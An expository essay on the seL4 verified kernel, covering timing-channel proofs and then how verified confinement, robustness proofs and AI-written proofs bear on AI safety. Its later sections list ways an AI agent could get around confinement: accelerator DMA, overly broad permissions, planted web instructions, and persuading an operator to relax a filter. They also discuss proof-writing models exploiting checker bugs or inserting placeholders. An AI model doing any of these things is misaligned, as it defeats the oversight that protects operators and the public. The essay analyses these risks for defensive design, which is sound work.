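In Meltdown, a user program tries to read an address in the kernel's memory. The processor blocks the read, but affected Intel chips first fetch the value and let the following instructions use it. If those instructions use the value to choose which cache line to load, the program can then work out the value by timing its own reads. This was a problem for seL4 because all its address spaces contain the fixed region of kernel memory described earlier.

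The seL4 team then worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In CSIRO's *Crisis*, the team offered a patch for 64-bit Intel processors called SKIM, which leaves only a small part of the kernel in reach while user programs run. A patch for 32-bit Intel processors was to follow. Meltdown contradicted no theorem about the 64-bit Intel build, since that build has never had a confidentiality proof. Its functional correctness proof, which the team completed in 2018, still held because Meltdown only reads memory.

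Spectre can make the kernel itself leak. Suppose the kernel checks that an index from a user program is within an array and only then reads the array. An attacker makes valid calls until the branch predictor expects the check to succeed, then passes an index that is far too large. The processor reads memory outside the array before the check completes, and leaves a trace in the cache before it discards the result. The guards in the correctness proof cannot prevent this because they rule out such reads only in the formal model of the C code.

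CSIRO wrote that the seL4 kernel was "currently vulnerable" to a Spectre attack from a user program but could probably be hardened easily. A patch of this kind stops one known attack. Time protection instead targets the timing channel that such attacks need to get the secret out. If the kernel clears the cache before another domain runs, a spy in that domain finds no trace there of what ran before.

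Time protection does not help, however, when a program attacks the kernel and reads the traces left in the caches within a single time slice, because the kernel clears the caches only when it switches domains. The kernel's page tables cover the kernel objects of every domain, so a misdirected speculative read could pick up another domain's secret. The kernel therefore still needs to be hardened against Spectre.

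### Towards a proof about time

In 2014 Cock and colleagues considered proofs about timing channels in an operating system "beyond the reach" of existing methods. By November 2018 members of the team had won a three-year grant to verify time protection, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*. The project's idea was that if two domains share no hardware state, the timing of one cannot depend on the other, so no one needs to calculate exact times. The problem is then to show which parts of the hardware each domain touches.

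Robert Sison and colleagues published a first formalisation in 2023. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, extended it and began to connect it to the seL4 proofs. Their model adds three things to the existing one:

- Flushable state, such as the first-level caches, which the kernel can clear.
- Partitionable state, such as the larger caches, which it can divide by colour.
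- A clock.

Nobody can say exactly which memory accesses a processor will make, or in what order, because manufacturers don't publish these details and change them between chips. The team therefore records only the set of addresses that the kernel might access during a step, and the proof covers every sequence of reads and writes to those addresses. If the set is {1, 2}, for example, the processor might read 1 and write 2, or write 2 twice.

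This also avoids the problem described earlier, that a correct implementation can leak through choices the specification leaves open. A property that holds for every possible sequence also holds for the one a particular chip produces.

The theorem, which Isabelle has checked, is conditional. Suppose that

1. the kernel touches only addresses that belong to the current domain,
2. every switch between domains clears and pads correctly, and
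3. the existing confidentiality property still holds when it also requires the sets of touched addresses to match in the two runs.

Under these conditions, confidentiality also holds in the larger model with caches and a clock. For seL4, the first and third conditions still need proofs. Reading memory now changes the recorded set, but hundreds of existing lemmas relied on reads changing nothing. By 2023, Buckley and colleagues had begun to repair the proofs of these lemmas but had made no significant progress on the refinement proofs.

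Although unfinished, the proof exposed a weakness in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had the kernel read all its shared data in a fixed order at each switch so that the cache always ended in the same state. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this unless one knows the processor's cache replacement policy. They solved the problem by removing almost all the shared data, leaving only a link to the next domain on the schedule. They also found that copying the kernel's stack at each switch was unnecessary.

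The team tested the new version on CVA6, an open RISC-V processor design. Two domains that shared a kernel leaked 0.0096 bits per observation through the kernel's code. With separate kernels, the measured leakage fell to 0.0001 bits, which random variation could explain.

The theorem so far covers only domains that never communicate. Most products need some communication, and even a one-way message can leak information back to the sender. If the key store sends a notification to the logger, the time this takes can depend on the logger's state. Buckley and colleagues expect to need a separate system call for such messages.

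*seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) listed the verification of time protection as ongoing research in April 2020. Heiser still described it as in progress in March 2026. The title of a June 2026 talk, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), also suggests that the proof was not finished. Proofcraft's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, announced in August 2026, is of the older kind and leaves out timing.

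### What such a theorem would assume about hardware

A finished proof would replace "the hardware has no timing leaks" with more specific assumptions, which a chip designer could check. Buckley and colleagues give most of them:

- The processor has an operation that resets all state inside the core, and the time this takes depends only on that state.
- The kernel can divide the larger caches by colour. How long an access takes there depends only on addresses that compete for the same sets.
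- While a domain runs, the processor touches only addresses in the recorded set, and its behaviour depends only on state that this domain can observe.
- The kernel can wait until a fixed time, and someone knows the longest time that clearing the caches can take.
- Only one core runs, with one thread at a time.

The first assumption was false for the mainstream Intel and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested, which had no instructions that could clear all the state in the branch predictors and prefetchers. Nils Wistoff of ETH Zürich and colleagues added an instruction to CVA6, `fence.t`, that resets everything in the core that is not part of the programmer's view of the machine. It can also do the padding. The instruction increased the size of the chip by 0.4% and took no longer than clearing the first-level data cache, which the kernel has to do anyway.

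CVA6 is a fairly simple processor. *fence.t.s* (2024) describes a similar instruction for the OpenC910, a faster processor that runs instructions out of order. Used with an experimental version of seL4 and a coloured second-level cache, the instruction closed every timing channel tested.

Speculative execution could violate the third assumption. If a processor runs ahead of a check and reads another domain's memory, it accesses an address outside the recorded set. The theorem would then not apply to that processor, even if `fence.t` worked perfectly.

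The padding also needs a reliable upper limit. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), it must cover the slowest possible flush plus any delay caused by the kernel being busy when the timer interrupt arrives. That delay depends on the kernel's worst-case execution time, which is currently only estimated for RISC-V. If the kernel overran the padding, the start of the next domain's turn would again reveal something about the previous one.

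Measurements can show that an assumption is false, as they did for Intel's prefetcher, but they cannot show that it holds for every program, as a proof about the chip's design could. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's detailed design meets a contract on what may affect its timing. A typical contract allows timing to depend only on the addresses a program accesses, the outcomes of its branches and the inputs of certain slow instructions. The work does not concern seL4, and time protection would need a different contract, one requiring that a reset leaves nothing behind and that the coloured parts of a cache do not affect each other. Proving it requires the processor's full design, which manufacturers publish for only a few chips.

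## What a proof about an AI system could promise

seL4's programmers wrote every line of the kernel and could explain what each line was for. Developers of AI systems such as language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, work differently. They choose an arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, called a neural network, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure then sets these numbers, the parameters, from data. Nobody decides what an individual parameter is for.

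A proof about the software that confines an AI system would limit what the system can reach, whatever the network computes, while a proof about the network's behaviour would limit the computation itself. seL4 is direct evidence about confinement and only a comparison for behaviour, but in both cases it shows what has to be in place before a theorem protects anybody.

### An AI agent on a verified kernel

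Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or sending web requests. The agent and the Linux system it needs run in a virtual machine on seL4. Three other components run beside the virtual machine: a filter that forwards approved network traffic, a store for the company's signing keys, and a supervisor that can stop the agent. The policy lets the agent send messages only to the filter.

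The integrity theorem treats the agent like any other user program. The formal model allows user programs to behave in any way, so the theorem doesn't depend on what the network learned, how capable it is or whether it tries to escape. If the premises hold, no sequence of system calls by the agent changes the signing keys, a claim that tests of the agent could not support. This includes calls that no human attacker has tried but a more capable agent may think of.

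Capabilities also let the company shut the agent down. As Heiser explains, the program that gave a subsystem its memory and channels can remove the subsystem by invalidating the capabilities for them. The supervisor can do this without the agent's cooperation, but it needs processor time, so the designer has to give it a suitable priority or budget.

Heiser adds that capability systems are not prone to "confused deputy" attacks, in which a caller tricks a privileged service into using the service's own rights on the caller's behalf. An AI agent can still misuse the rights it holds. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the kernel allows any resulting request that the agent has the right to make.

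A capable AI agent is a greater threat to a proof's premises than to its theorem. The fault behind the stale-capability crash on 32-bit Arm was in public code for almost twelve years before anyone fixed it. An agent that searches for such faults faster than people do is more likely to find a false premise and exploit it. Defenders can use the same ability to search first.

### Ways around the kernel

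Companies usually run large AI models on servers with dozens of processor cores and several accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic in neural networks. seL4 has no verified configuration for a machine like this. The proofs cover only seL4 running on one core, and the build for 64-bit Intel-compatible processors has no integrity proof even on one core.

| Way around confinement | What the present proofs give | What would help |
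|---|---|---|
| An accelerator writes to memory by DMA | Nothing, because they assume that such devices are absent or behave well | Verified kernel support for restricting devices |
| An attacker controls the accelerator's driver | Limits on the driver's system calls, none on the device | The same, or a verified driver |
| Several cores run the kernel at once | Nothing | A proof for a multikernel or a similar design |
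| The setup grants too much network access | Enforcement of the mistaken permission | A check of the setup against the right policy |
| The agent persuades a person to help it | Delivery of the message | Nothing in the kernel |

An accelerator reads the model's parameters from memory and writes its results back by itself, so the gap in the proofs around DMA affects the main computation. Heiser's group wrote a small replacement driver for an Ethernet controller, but few developers could do the same for an accelerator. The others would have to reuse the Linux driver in a virtual machine. Heiser advises against reusing drivers for safety-critical devices because users have to trust so much code.

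In the programme for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Riverside Research describes a prototype for multicore Intel-compatible processors. The kernel runs on only one core, and programs on the other cores forward their system calls to it. This design might suit the existing single-core proof, but the team has so far offered only a preliminary idea of how a proof for it would work.

A more modest design looks feasible sooner. The company could leave the AI system on an ordinary server and put seL4 on a small single-core computer between that server and the network. This computer could use the plain 32-bit Arm build, which has all of seL4's proofs. Even if the agent took over its own server completely, it would still have to send everything through the filter on the small computer, provided the server had no other connection. The small computer's network cards use DMA, so somebody would have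 to verify or trust their drivers. The filter's code would also need a proof, which is realistic because components of this kind are small. Heiser reports that most modules in LionsOS, his group's seL4-based operating system, have fewer than 500 lines, and he expects the system's verification to finish in 2027.

Designs of this kind do not correct wrong permissions. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models break into the systems of real organisations. A verified kernel would have enforced the mistaken settings as reliably as the intended ones, just as it would let a driver write to a page of keys that had been mapped to it by mistake. LionsOS reduces the opportunities for such mistakes because nobody handles individual capabilities. Instead, the designer fixes the modules and their permitted interactions when building the system, though the designer can still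 specify a wrong connection.

Harm can also travel through a connection that the designer intended. Suppose the filter lets the agent query databases on the internet. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anybody could prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in some old database server through a series of ordinary requests. The proof would need to include the code of every system the program might contact. A designer can avoid the problem by preventing the program from affecting anything, but then the program is useless.

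People are the hardest channel to describe. An agent's answers are useful because people read them and act on them. If the agent asks an operator to relax the filter and the operator agrees, the integrity theorem then holds for the new policy. Anjana Rajan, who formerly led US national policy on formal methods at the White House, writes more generally in her keynote abstract for the 2026 summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

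### The network as a mathematical object

Nothing about neural networks puts them beyond the reach of proof. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. The whole network is therefore a function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, and the statement

∀ x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

is true or false for any exactly described sets X and Y. Such a network is in some ways simpler than a kernel, because it has no pointers or interrupts and always finishes after a known number of steps.

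Computers round the results of arithmetic, and on parallel chips the rounding can vary between runs because the order of additions can vary. A theorem that assumes exact arithmetic must allow for this, much as seL4's theorem about C code needs a link to the machine code.

A larger difficulty is choosing which property to prove. Nobody has described "gives harmless answers" as precisely as seL4's specification describes the kernel. Researchers have instead proved narrower properties, and the standard example is local robustness.

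### Local robustness

A tiny change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give it a different label. Local robustness rules this out around one chosen input x. Let the network compute a score fᵢ(x) for each possible label i and answer with the label that has the highest score. The network is robust at x within distance ε if

∀ x′: (|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j) ⟹ argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

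Here j runs over the input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. In words, the label stays the same if every input number changes by at most ε.

Testing cannot settle this even for small images. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels. If each pixel can stay the same or change by one brightness level in either direction, the image has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10³⁷⁴.

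A network with two inputs shows how a proof covers them all. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ + 1

and answers "stop sign" if m is positive. At x = (2, 0), both h₁ and h₂ are 2, so m is 1. Now let each input vary by up to ε. The quickest method carries a lower and an upper limit through each step. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε, so m is at least (2 − 2ε) − (2 + 2ε) + 1 = 1 − 4ε.

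This limit is valid but too low, because it pairs the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single x₁ produces both. In this range neither max has any effect and x₁ cancels, so m is exactly 2x₂ + 1, and its smallest value is 1 − 2ε.

| ε | Lower limit on m from the quick method | Smallest possible m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | The quick method proves robustness |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | Robust, but the quick method cannot show it |
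| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 | Not robust: (2, −0.6) gets another label |

The exact calculation takes much more computation in a larger network. Whenever ε is large enough for a sum to be either positive or negative, the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately, so each such sum can double the number of combinations. With 60 of them there may be 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. Practical tools calculate quick limits and split only some of the sums into cases, and they often end without an answer.

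Published figures for the largest verified networks are hard to find. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned web page, gives a limit of about one million neurons (the sums in a network) "in specialized cases" but does not name the networks, so the figure deserves little weight. Even if it is right, a language model is harder to verify than its neuron count suggests. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has about 4.7 million such neurons, but it computes all of them again for each piece of text in its input. It also multiplies computed values by each other, which loosens the bounds a verifier can prove.

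The property guarantees little. It holds around one x at a time, so it covers the images somebody checked but does not settle what happens with new ones. It does not require the label at x to be correct. It also does not cover changes beyond the allowed distance, such as a sticker on the sign or a photograph taken at an angle. A network that answers "stop sign" to everything is robust at every x for every ε, just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a careless specification of sorting.

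It is hard even to define which text inputs should count as close. "Do not open the valve" and "Do now open the valve" differ by one letter, but a system that treated them alike to satisfy a robustness requirement would be dangerous.

### Extracting an algorithm and proving it correct

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the optimistic side. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that does any intellectual task as well as a human expert. Tegmark and Omohundro's case does not require verifying a giant neural network as it stands.

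In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes verifying an algorithm extracted from a neural network. His group trained a network to add numbers, then used an automatic tool to study the network and produce Python code for the algorithm it had learned. The group rewrote the algorithm in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those that never occurred in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but he uses it to argue that the law should ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

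With this method, users can run the extracted program and discard the network, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. Training serves only to discover the algorithm. But addition is easy to specify, because everyone agrees on what the sum of two numbers is. A tool might also extract readable code for a program that gives medical advice, but users would have no statement to prove about that code.

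Omohundro argued in a 2024 reply to a critic that engineers should design systems for verification from the start. He answers the common objection that no method can verify every possible program by saying that nobody needs one that can, since "we are *designing* our systems so that they can be verified". The design of seL4 supports his argument, as its developers left out function pointers, a kernel heap and most concurrency partly because these would have made the proof harder.

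Omohundro's reply also narrows the goal to infrastructure that withstands attack by AI systems. He wants confinement on a larger scale, using software without security holes and hardware with proven controls on how much computing an AI system may use and whether it can copy itself. Another commenter objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge" and expects the period before all AI systems run on proven infrastructure to be the most dangerous.

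### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, generalized the approach. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states the property the system should have. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be weaker than a full proof. For example, it may hold only in the long run.

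The world model can be incomplete, but it must include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where exact knowledge is missing, it should allow too many possible behaviors rather than too few. seL4's proof already has this structure. Its hardware model and arbitrary user programs form the world model, its abstract specification states the property, and Isabelle is the verifier. Because user programs are treated as arbitrary, the model allows more behaviors than real programs would show.

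A warehouse robot shows how this could work for an AI system in the physical world. A network proposes the robot's speed, and a small checking program overrides it when necessary. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while moving. The world model contains a reaction delay t, a braking rate b and a top speed p for people. At speed v, the robot needs a clear distance of at least

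v·t + v²/(2b) + p·(t + v/b)

The first two terms are how far the robot travels before it stops, and the last is how far a person can walk towards it in that time. With v = 2 m/s, t = 0.2 s, b = 2 m/s² and p = 1.5 m/s, the result is 0.4 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.2 metres. If the checker allows 2 m/s only when nobody is within 3.2 metres, and brakes as soon as somebody is, the property holds whichever network proposes the speeds, and nobody has to understand the network to prove it.

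For a person running at 4 m/s, the robot needs 6.2 metres of clear floor, so the guarantee fails for anyone who runs. Setting p to 13 m/s would cover the fastest sprinters, but the robot would then need 17 metres and would hardly move. A wet floor reduces b. A robot that blocks a fire exit can still meet the specification.

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop such methods. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that checks other AI systems' actions against a world model, as the checking program does with the robot's.

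By 2026 much of the discussion had moved to world models that AI systems learn from data. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn a predictive model while building a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which researchers measured how far the simplified model deviates from the learned one, or guaranteed that an agent's new way of choosing actions performs no worse than its old one. For the robot, such measurements would replace the guesses for b and p with values that have known error margins.

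A model's measured error rate applies to the situations in which it was measured. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory, its predictions, the planning, the execution or later updates, and then lead to unsafe decisions. A robot's model might predict 99.9% of movements correctly but make most of its errors when predicting how children move. An agent that plans with a faulty model also tends to choose plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, because those plans look best.

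### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against the most important AI threats, at least in the near term. He argues mainly that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world that people care about.

He illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not crash the onboard software. They proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. If proofs had eliminated all of the software risk, the failure rate would still have been around 40%.

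For the worst threats, Dickson thinks it is hopeless to try to close the gap by modeling the physical world too. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that proving this would require predicting what an unknown virus does to a person, which would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google's scientists had just spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

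A reader also needs to know that the proof describes the system they are using. Dickson notes that checking this would take thorough and repeated inspection of hardware and software, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a proof applies to the system answering them. seL4's users have a much easier task, since they can build the kernel from published code and compare their options with the list of verified configurations, but even they sometimes got a different kernel from the one in the proof.

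The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* reaches a similar conclusion about biology, where the function of much human RNA is still unknown. He welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doesn't think they can replace research on AI safety. He thinks building verified tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive.

One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he attacks a version of the proposal that nobody made. A DNA machine does not need a proof that its products are harmless in every body. It needs an answer to a narrower question, for example whether it can make certain known pathogens. The specification could then be a list:

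∀ s: (the machine makes s) ⟹ (s contains no sequence on the list L)

A verifier can prove this about the machine's control software without simulating cells. The reply is right that such a theorem is within reach, and it would be worth having. But it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from L, including the new ones that worry people most about AI. Biological knowledge is needed to compile L, and the proof takes that list as given.

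Omohundro disputes that the physical world lacks exact rules. He points out that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience and that engineering disciplines have tested formal models. Another commenter answered that engineers don't derive those models from fundamental physics. They choose approximations to suit each task, fit them to measurements, and add large safety margins for what they cannot model. This practice keeps bridges standing, but it gives tested estimates with margins, which is close to what Dickson expects.

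The warehouse robot example partly supports both sides. Dickson is right that the 3.2-metre figure depends on measured braking and assumed walking speeds, so the result is a conditional statement about the world. But the seL4 theorem is conditional too, and people have used it to find errors and locate the remaining risk. The complete simulation Dickson demands is necessary only where no simple, cautious limit would do. Such limits exist for stopping distances, but no one knows of any for the effects of a novel virus or of a persuasive text on its readers.

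### AI systems that write proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proving but thought the real obstacles lay in modelling and specification. Omohundro wrote in the same year that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI's progress in proving theorems has since exceeded the cautious forecasts.

Several groups have used seL4's proofs as a test. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 200,000 proof steps from seL4, each with an explanation of why it works, excluding steps from the theorems they later used for testing. Given a theorem with the relevant definitions and lemmas, the model writes a complete proof in one go, and Isabelle checks it. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, though on a different and smaller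 set.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, had their model propose one step at a time:

1. The model sees the current goal in Isabelle and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. For steps that fail, a program tries similar lemmas or other standard proof methods.
3. Other tools discard goals that repeat earlier ones or have a counterexample.
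4. The search continues from the most promising goals. If it gets stuck, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, makes a last attempt.

Isabelle saves much of the work by refuting false goals. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model generated 8,445 proof steps. Of these, 44.2% led to goals that repeated others, and 52.3% of the rest led to false goals.

The system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems it was given, against 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. This somewhat overstates its ability, because many seL4 theorems have proofs of only a line or two. Its success rate fell to around 20% for the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of proof in the test. He and colleagues estimate that the system saves 71.1% of human effort, but they measured this by giving it the first part of a human proof, which a person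 starting from nothing would have to find.

In both experiments, people had already stated every theorem, including the smaller ones used to prove the larger ones. Neither experiment tested whether a model could discover which invariants to prove, which was a good part of the seL4 team's work in 2009.

Larger models have since handled whole projects:

- Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, had language models turn 39 sections of a topology text into 78,277 lines of Isabelle/HOL in 19 active days.
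- Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant Lean, describes a proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which checks how programs use references to data. It took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without.
- Google DeepMind verified the cryptographic core of the messaging protocol Signal in four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

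The Signal proof is the closest to seL4, because it concerns compiled code that many people use. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean for it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million of those lines deal with the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million with the machine instructions. The article compares the project with twenty years for seL4, but the seL4 figure is in person-years, and the two projects differ in other ways. Google DeepMind has not disclosed what its project cost, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that earlier verification work at Signal helped.

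### The work that stays with people

Making proofs easier to produce changes how the work is divided. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the result depends on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers must trust, and on assumptions about the low-level cryptographic components. Those lines are less than half a percent of the proof but more than five times the 4,900 lines of seL4's abstract specification in 2009. Human experts reviewed every specification. The proof does not cover the Signal app, the phone or the people at either end of a conversation.

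It is far easier for a reader to check what a theorem in pure mathematics claims than what a proof about software claims. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean written with the company's AI model Claude. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that no human can read the proof. But the hypothesis fits in one sentence, mathematicians have agreed on its wording for over a century, and Lean's developers expressed "full confidence" in the proof after a day. A statement about software takes thousands of lines that nobody outside the project has studied, and there is no agreed statement of what "this AI system is safe" means. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that goes wrong once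 real people use a program.

The best-documented projects divide labour along this line. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (a 2026 paper on an in-order weak-memory ISA) describes a proof about a processor design, written mostly by AI agents in the proof assistant Rocq. The agents could change intermediate lemmas freely, because these do not affect the final statement, but they needed the researchers' approval to change the hardware design or a specification.

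In the same project, the agents found an error in the specification of the fast processor, which allowed some behaviour that the simpler reference model forbids. They gave examples and proposed the right correction. So AI systems can help with specifications, at least where there is a second formal description to compare with. If there is only a person's intention to check against, a model can guess what the person meant, but somebody still has to confirm the guess.

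When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes practical to test a specification. Google DeepMind's team put two old, long-fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. If it had instead proved the faulty version secure, the specification would have been too weak to exclude a known bug. Developers could run such tests routinely by introducing a thousand different faults into the code and checking each time whether it can still be proved correct. This would quickly expose a sorting specification that accepts an empty list as the output for any input. It would not reveal a mistaken assumption built into both the specification and the code, as happened with GetAddress.

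AI-written proofs depend more on the proof checker being correct. A bug in Isabelle is unlikely to matter when mistakes are honest, because the bug would have to coincide with a false claim by accident. But training a system to get proofs accepted rewards it for finding and using such a bug. The system might also insert an unproved axiom or a placeholder such as "sorry", so Zhang and colleagues counted only proofs that contained no "sorry". Independent checkers are the best defence. Programmers have written Lean's core in several programming languages, and one version is unlikely to share a bug with another.

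Omohundro recommends a general way to use AI that people do not trust. The AI proposes a design or an action along with a proof that it meets a stated goal, and a small trusted program checks the proof before anyone acts on it. This works for any goal that somebody can state.

If proofs took less labour, they could close the agent's ways around the kernel listed in the upper rows of the table. This would take an integrity proof for Intel-compatible processors, a model of the unit that restricts devices, and a proof for several cores, all of which require mainly skilled labour. The seL4 Foundation thinks that every assumption about low-level kernel code could in theory be eliminated, but that there will always be "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world", which measurements have to support. The ways around the kernel in the lower rows, a permission that should not exist and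 a person who agrees to help, would remain.
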